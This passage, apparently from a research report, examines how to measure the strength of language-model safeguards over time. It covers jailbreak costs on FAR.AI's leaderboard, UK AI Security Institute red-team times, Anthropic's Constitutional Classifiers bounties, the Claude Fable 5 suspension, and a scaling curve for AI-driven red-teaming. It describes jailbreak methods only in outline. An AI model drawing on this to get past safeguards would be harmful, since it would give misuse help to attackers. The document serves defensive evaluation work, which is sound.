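Language model defenses show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Nasr and colleagues write that existing attack ideas were enough to break the defenses, and they noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacks that worked. In an especially clear case, cited by Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler completely broke Circuit Breakers after making three changes to an attack that its inventors had used themselves. However, the automated attacks on the AgentDojo defenses used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their attempts. Spotlighting dates from 2024, so its inventors had no model that good to attack it with. Better models had made old ideas easier to apply, much as coding agents did for factoring.

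The competition is stronger evidence of weak testing, because the inventors of Spotlighting could also have recruited human attackers in 2024. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. But few academic groups have $20,000 for prizes, and Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to at least spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand.

The margin calculation should account for weak tests and attack progress separately. A weak test overstates a defense's current strength, and the remedy is a better test. Attack progress belongs in the allowances for drift and jumps. Confusing the two leads to absurd forecasts. The MetaSecAlign paper appeared in July 2025 and the attack on the defense in October, so a defender who treated the rise from 2 to 96 percent as drift would conclude that no defense can last more than a few months. A careful test in July would probably have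 found most of that weakness.

Measuring attack progress properly would require a fixed defended model, a strong test at its release, and new attempts every year by people with similar skills and budgets. Image researchers come close, because they can download old models and everyone follows the same limit on changes to a picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why progress is harder to track for language models. An attacker may type anything, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and the models that researchers use as judges make mistakes or are themselves fooled by the attack.

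In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack with a high success rate may fail when someone tries to reproduce it, and that two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses. A new kind of attack could therefore appear without changing the success rate. Rando and colleagues also note that companies update commercial models without notice. Two tests a year apart may therefore have had different targets, and a change in the result could be due to the attackers or to the defense.

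## Frontier model safeguards measured in hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI attack commercial models with the developers' own safeguards in place and report results in hours and dollars. A margin calculation starts from a defense's measured strength, and these results are the closest available approximation. Few such results exist, and they mostly compare different models instead of following one model over time.

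### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute timed an expert red-teamer searching for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and over seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long, or 5.3 bits.

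The 40-fold increase measures investment in defense. Several companies had added real-time monitoring, improved their safety training and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Biological misuse was one of the domains they defended most heavily, and the institute saw much less progress in other domains. A defender therefore can't use the increase to estimate how fast attacks improve, which is the rate needed to set a discount.

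The two times also cover different kinds of work. The red-teamer attacked the first system using a vulnerability that was already public, so that time excludes the work of finding it. The second system required a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak had leaked before the developer fixed it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice can copy a published one.

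### Differences between companies and kinds of request

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies gives approximate times for two more comparisons. He calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 | 5.3 |
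| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 4.9 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 3.3 |

Robustness varies between kinds of request by nearly as much as it rose over six months. A developer who measures five hours for biological requests cannot apply that figure to the model's other safeguards, which may last ten minutes. Robustness also varies between companies, which makes any trend based on two systems unreliable. If the institute had tested the five-hour model first and the 30-minute model six months later, the same method would have shown robustness falling tenfold.

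More capable models have not been much harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness in a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight positive trend in the same data, but it is small compared with the 40-fold difference, which he attributes to targeted investment. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability in the next model to provide a safety margin. The institute suggests that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its defenses don't also improve.

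### What a universal jailbreak cost in July 2026

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced relevant and usable harmful answers to at least 75 percent of the requests, or 54 of the 72.

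Running all 1,500 variants on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them first. They tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, again with a 50 percent threshold, and ran those that passed on the full set. Automated graders judged the answers. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

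The headline cost is an average, calculated by dividing the amount spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 jailbreaks, and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18. These figures imply total charges of only about $3,700 for using Grok and $5,000 for using Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also modeled someone who stops at the first success. This attacker takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A variant that passes gets a longer test of 103 requests in all, enough to establish with reasonable confidence that it clears the 75 percent threshold. The expected cost is the product of four factors:

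*cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried per success × correction for near-duplicates*

The correction raises the cost when most working jailbreaks are versions of one trick. Ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten unrelated weaknesses do, because an attacker who hasn't found the trick has no other weakness to find. The table gives the results by domain.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
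|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The estimated cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the estimation method. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, the model of a careful attacker gives $206, and the same attacker model without the initial screening gives $954. This 40-fold range, for one AI model in one domain, is as large as the difference the institute reported between two systems. The four AI models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the leaderboard is much better evidence of which safeguards are stronger than of how much any of them costs to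 break.

The widely quoted gap between $58 and $14,200 also mixes two methods, since the first figure is an average spend and the second comes from the model of a single attacker. Using that model for both figures, the strongest systems cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in the four domains where Grok failed, a gap of six to seven bits instead of eight.

### Why $14,200 is only a minimum

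The entries listed as "more than $14,200" are censored observations. No attempts succeeded, so the researchers used the upper bound on the success rate from the rule of three.

Under the researchers' formula, the minimum rises with the number of failed variants, so ten times as many would have raised it about tenfold, to $142,000, with no change in the models. The same minimum also applies to all four models in biology, including the two that did badly elsewhere, so the random search can't rank them there.

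Even the minimum applies only to the average attacker. If the average cost were exactly $14,200 and attackers searched at random, about one in 20 would succeed for less than $730. A developer worried about many independent attackers would need a larger margin than the average suggests, because some are likely to get lucky.

The attacker's skill also affects the figures. Of the experienced red-teamer's 500 variants, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were for Grok and 18 were for Gemini. The red-teamer's success rate was therefore 12 times higher for Grok (77 percent against 6.3 percent) and 26 times higher for Gemini (46 percent against 1.8 percent).

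The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates fell in nearly the same order under both searches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert's advantage was 3.6 bits for Grok and 4.7 bits for Gemini. A tester who used random search one year and an expert the next would therefore measure several bits of apparent attack progress even if no new attack had appeared.

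The researchers also tested Grok 4.3, two weeks before its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. As in the institute's results, the improvement in biology did not extend to other kinds of request.

### Success rates at the end of 2026

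More recent figures count successful attempts, not the cost of a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming contests, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. It covers 54 models. For three models from November 2026, the rates were:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
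|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success on chemical misuse after about 50 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for an earlier OpenAI model, for two reasons. Gray Swan takes its attacks from contests where people adapt to the target, while FAR.AI's toolkit did not adapt. Also, one success does not mean that the same attack works on most requests in a domain.

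Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8 percent). Among the 24 models with published success rates, the rates ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a factor of 38.

Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. A rise from 2.8 to 4 percent in the next contest could therefore mean that attacks had improved, that more of the best attackers had taken part, or that Gray Swan had included weaker models.

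### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy. Users can switch off any separate filters and cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. The planning horizon in the margin calculation therefore has no end, because the safeguards would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

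In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three attacks, which they estimated would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The first succeeded on 100 percent of requests and the other two on 99.6 percent. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

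The 15-minute attack was the oldest. Someone had posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the successor. A safety margin for future attacks is of little use if the defense still fails against attacks that are already public. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters, so publishing the weights does not fully explain the failure.

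Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as badly. Moonshot introduced it on October 24, 2026, and planned to publish the weights. On November 9, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4 percent under attack. A test using only direct requests would have given both models nearly perfect scores.

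Moonshot had also reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A jailbroken model is less useful to an attacker if it lacks the skill to help, so the 99.4 percent figure does not measure how much harm an attacker could do. For example, the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits, NIST reported, but on a simulated attack against a company network the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

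An open-weight model's limited capability may thus provide a safety margin that its refusals do not, though only until a more capable model appears. The institute also says that strong safeguards on the leading closed models can delay misuse and give others time to prepare, a period it calls an "adaptation buffer".

### What a trend line would need

The 40-fold rise that the institute measured combines changes in the defense and in the attacks. In bits,

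*change in attack time = gain in defense − gain in attack*

The 5.3-bit change could reflect a 5.3-bit gain in defense with no progress by attackers, or an 8.3-bit gain offset by three bits of progress by attackers. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, so attackers probably made some progress, but nobody has published how much.

As with the published defenses, separating the two terms would require the same people to test a fixed target repeatedly with the same method and effort. Each existing record fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

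| Record | Measure | Dates | Main obstacle to a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Two systems, 2024–2025 | Different systems, and one of the attacks was already public |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of a universal jailbreak | June–July 2026 | Two rounds two weeks apart, with a fixed set of attacks |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Successes per attempt | November 2026 | Participants and models change between contests |
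| FAR.AI's open-weight tests | Success rate under attack | May and November 2026 | Different models, with rates already near 100% |

FAR.AI's dollar estimate is proportional to the price the developer charges per attempt, so a 50 percent price cut would look like the loss of one bit of security. A series of cost estimates should therefore also include the number of attempts.

FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out and to revise its attacks periodically. Running the July 2026 attacks on later models would show whether defenses had improved against those attacks, although developers can train against a known set. To measure how much attacks had improved, the researchers would need to run later attacks on the models of July 2026. If they ran the old and new attacks on the same models at each revision, they could tell how much of any change in results came from the new attacks.

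A common severity scale would also help, because a jailbreak that yields one vague answer is much less serious than one that unlocks answers across a whole domain. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed such a scale, modeled on the standard ratings for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

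The nonprofit SecureBio has begun measuring refusals repeatedly, but not attacks. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores hardly moved between October 6 and November 5, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

Safeguards can also weaken from one model version to the next, even when attacks do not improve. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, supplied by OpenAI with its biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help evading screening. Comparable test versions of earlier models had refused more often. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request, before the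 public release on November 17. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the remaining layers would have protected users. But a safety margin measured on the previous version's own refusals would have been wrong for the new version's.

A well-defended commercial model would be a better fixed target than an open-weight one. Anyone can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model, but attacks on the two that FAR.AI tested already succeed almost every time and have little room to improve. The developer of a commercial model would have to keep an old version running for testers, with its classifiers and all other safeguards unchanged since release.

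## Anthropic's classifier safeguards from 2025 to 2026

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published test results for successive versions of a defense called Constitutional Classifiers. Because the defense changed between tests, the results can't separate progress in attacks from changes in the defense. But most of the tests concerned the same kinds of weapons and used similar scoring, so they are easier to compare than results from different companies.

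### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Anthropic first writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier updates its score with each word or part of a word the main model produces, and can stop an answer before it is finished. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

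### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards.

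None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, so Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. Four succeeded on the hardest question and over 30 on the easiest. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most where one answer is enough to do harm, because the defense is then only as strong as it was on the easiest question.

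The prototype was also too strict for commercial use, since it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues built a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent. It blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the bounty's participants never attacked this version, so the 4,720 hours and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

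### The public demonstration of February 2025

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

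Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to adapt it for some questions and supply parts of one answer. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The participants had an easier task than real attackers because they received automated feedback on which answers were good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

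The bounty found no universal jailbreak and the later demonstration found one, but the two results are statistically compatible. By the rule of three, finding none in 4,720 hours excludes only rates higher than about one per 1,600 hours. The demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours, and at that rate the bounty would have had a 28 percent chance of finding none. Chance could therefore explain the difference without a weaker defense or better attackers, although this calculation makes the simplifying assumption that every hour of attack is equally productive.

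### Cheaper versions in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The last-generation system has separate input and output classifiers, like the original. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. In the two-stage system, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes almost no compute to run.

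The table gives the results of paid red-teaming. A high-risk attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing overhead (last generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
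| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well measured, but the gain in robustness is less certain. High-risk attacks per query fell by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 bits, between the last-generation and production systems, but the production system's rate is based on a single attack. If the production system had been no stronger than its predecessor, testers would have found about four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The lack of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and if a defense yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would have found none in that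 time 63 percent of the time.

The result also depended on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even the time needed for one attack depends greatly on whose hours a tester counts. The person who found the high-risk attack on the production system needed 30 hours, while all the red-teamers together spent 58 times as long, a difference of almost six bits. A developer worried about one skilled attacker should plan around the 30 hours. The total is more useful for estimating how often a large crowd of attackers will succeed.

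The four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find, whereas nobody had found one for the prototype a year earlier. Better attacks may explain some of the difference, since Cunningham and colleagues describe weaknesses that the first round of testing had missed. But Anthropic had also made the classifiers much less strict, setting the newer ones to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats. The record doesn't separate the effect of loosening the classifiers from that of attackers' progress.

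The production system offers some evidence on whether layers of defense fail together. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, those exchanges came from earlier red-teaming, and an attacker who targeted the probe and the classifier at once might find more weaknesses that they share.

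### Claude Fable 5: three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a wider set of classifiers that also covered cyberattacks. It gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

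The first public claim of a jailbreak came less than 48 hours after Fable 5's release, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). Anthropic denied that the researcher had bypassed its classifiers. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic concluded Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

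Other jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 since the day of its release, when 0DIN, a bug-bounty program for AI models, tried its collection of known jailbreaks. Andre Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on the earlier Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline measures progress only against old attacks, and the count for Fable 5 is a minimum because 0DIN lost access before it finished testing.

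On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order was the first in which the administration required an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called the jailbreak narrow and objected that recalling models for this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Later tests supported the company's claim that the output was unremarkable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker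 models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same demonstration.

The administration described a much more serious failure. It said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That would be close to a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks.

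Outsiders had little evidence for checking either account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order, and Amazon declined to discuss details. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a cybersecurity executive who had seen the findings said the research was not geared toward offense. The eventual remedy also fits Anthropic's account better, because a classifier aimed at one technique would have done little about a general loss of safeguards.

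### The terms of the model's return

Administration officials initially demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts called impossible, according to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*, a summary of *WIRED* reporting. The government accepted less than that and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

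Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. If the technique had worked on every attempt before, an attacker would now need over 100 attempts on average, a gain of at least 6.6 bits against that technique only. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

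Anthropic made several commitments to the government at the same time:

- It would give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.
- It would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes for independent testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments and did not say whether the government had made any of them a condition of lifting the controls.

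### Different discounts for universal and narrow bypasses

The table lists the main results and the first bypasses that followed.

| Result announced | First reported bypass | Kind of bypass | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2025: no universal jailbreak in the first bounty | Sixth and seventh days of the demonstration that opened on February 3 | One universal, one borderline, two sets of separate jailbreaks | Anthropic paid prizes and used the findings in later versions |
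| January 2026: no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the bounty | Footnote in the same paper | Universal, found by outside experts | None described |
| June 9, 2026: no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in pre-release tests | Less than 48 hours after release | Disputed; Anthropic found no bypass of its classifiers | Anthropic reviewed the examples and recent usage |
| Same | Amazon's report, known to the government by June 12 | Narrow according to Anthropic, broad according to the administration | Suspension on June 12, new classifier, return on July 1 |

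The first bypass took more than five days in 2025 and less than two in 2026, but this does not show that the safeguards had weakened, because participants in 2025 had to get answers to all eight questions, while a single disputed example made news in 2026. Nobody had publicly reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when Anthropic announced its return on June 30, and FAR.AI's random search in July found none.

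A universal jailbreak removes most of a safeguard's value for a whole domain until the developer fixes it, so a defender should discount that value according to how often one is likely to appear and how long it will work. At the demonstration's rate, attackers who together spent 3,700 hours a month would find about one a month. For a narrow jailbreak, the defender should discount the safeguard's value only on the tasks the jailbreak opens up, and little or not at all if public tools already perform those tasks as well. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding was of this harmless kind. The defender should still count narrow jailbreaks, because attackers may use several to achieve what a universal one would, as two of the winners did in 2025.

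### A scale for severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The July 2026 draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four questions:

1. **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
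2. **Breadth:** On how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work?
3. **Ease of weaponization:** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
4. **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

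A jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. It falls when other tools catch up, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, and can rise when somebody publishes the method, because its discoverability score goes up. A defender planning a year ahead would have to forecast both changes.

The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because rating Amazon's jailbreak requires knowing what it could do, and the two sides disagreed about that. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability and would rate CJS-0. If the administration was right, it would score high on both capability and breadth.

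### Looser safeguards after the return

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers broad, then began to narrow them within months. It said that starting with a very broad biology classifier had let it release the model while it was still refining the safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. FAR.AI's July result therefore came from a stricter system than the one customers were using by September.

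Fewer interventions would not weaken protection if the company removed only false alarms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides a partial check. Franco ran two kinds of automated attack on three models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The attacks succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1.

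The newest model was the easiest to jailbreak overall, but the classifiers were probably not the main reason. Success rates for developing software exploits and for ransomware stayed near zero on both Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests involving psychological manipulation, white-collar crime and violence, which the cybersecurity and biology classifiers were not built to catch. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the threefold rise in the success rate (about 1.6 bits) reflects changes in both the defense and the attacker.

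## Forecasting attack success from the capability of the attacker

A newer attacking model, like the one Franco used against Fable 5.1, may succeed more often against the same defense. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another. They fitted a curve that predicts the success rate from the attacker's and target's scores on an ordinary benchmark. If the curve holds for future models, a defender can use it to estimate how much more often attacks on a safeguard will succeed as attackers get better models.

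### Six hundred pairs of models

The researchers tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, which the researchers first trained on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In most of the attacks, the attacking model wrote a request, read the target's reply and tried again. The success rate was the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of about 25 attempts worked. The team ran up to four published attack methods on each pair of attacker and target and kept the best result.

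The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. Unlocking had changed the attackers' exam scores by at most four percentage points. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost linearly with its score. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak, especially those that scored above 0.62, the strongest attacker's score.

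### The capability-gap curve

Simply subtracting one score from the other would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as equal to a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second removes ten-elevenths of the remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

*logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))*

*gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)*

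On this scale the first rise is 0.54 and the second is 2.5. The researchers convert the success rate in the same way and fit a straight line for each target:

*logit(success rate) = k × gap + b*

The slope k determines how quickly success rises with the gap, and b determines the success rate when the two models have equal scores. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100 percent.

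Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.41, and its fitted values are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The prediction for an attack by Vicuna 7B, which scored 0.21, takes three steps:

1. The logits are −1.32 for the attacker and −0.36 for the target, so the gap is −0.96.
2. The predicted logit of the success rate is 1.45 × (−0.96) − 0.43 = −1.82.
3. The odds of success are e^(−1.82), or 0.16 to 1, which is a success rate of 14 percent.

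The table applies the same curve to other scores. The last two rows assume a more capable target with equally good safety training, so k and b stay the same.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.41 | −0.96 | 14% |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 69% |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.75 | 89% |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 15% |

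### Deployed models lose ground, and so do human testers

The first four rows, read downward, describe a developer who keeps the same model in service while attackers improve. If every request were equally hard and the 25 attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would rise from 0.6 percent in the first row to 4.6 percent in the third, a loss of about three bits. The stronger attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, is newer and ten times larger than Vicuna 7B, so this loss is not an annual rate.

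Anyone can unlock an open-weight model, so attackers can use models at least as capable as the best open-weight ones. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, a model that leads the field at its release will face unlocked attackers of equal capability within a year. Panfilov and colleagues advise retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out. A developer could therefore plan until the next such release instead of until a fixed date.

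The curve also predicts that an attacker who does not improve will do worse against each new generation of models. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on the exam, and forecast that human red-teamers will succeed less often as models pass that score. If so, a developer whose human testers find fewer jailbreaks each year could wrongly conclude that its safeguards have improved, even though attackers who use newer models are doing as well as before.

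That forecast depends heavily on the logit scale. The researchers also tried the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted the data slightly better. On this scale, a person at 0.898 can never fall more than 0.11 behind a model, because no model can score above 1. That is a sixth of the distance between Vicuna 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on this scale. A logit gap, by contrast, can grow without limit. The researchers preferred logits because they expect logits to work better for future high-scoring models, but their strongest attacker scored only 0.62, so the data can't show which scale is right for scores near 1.

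### Why capability can matter within a curve and hardly at all between models

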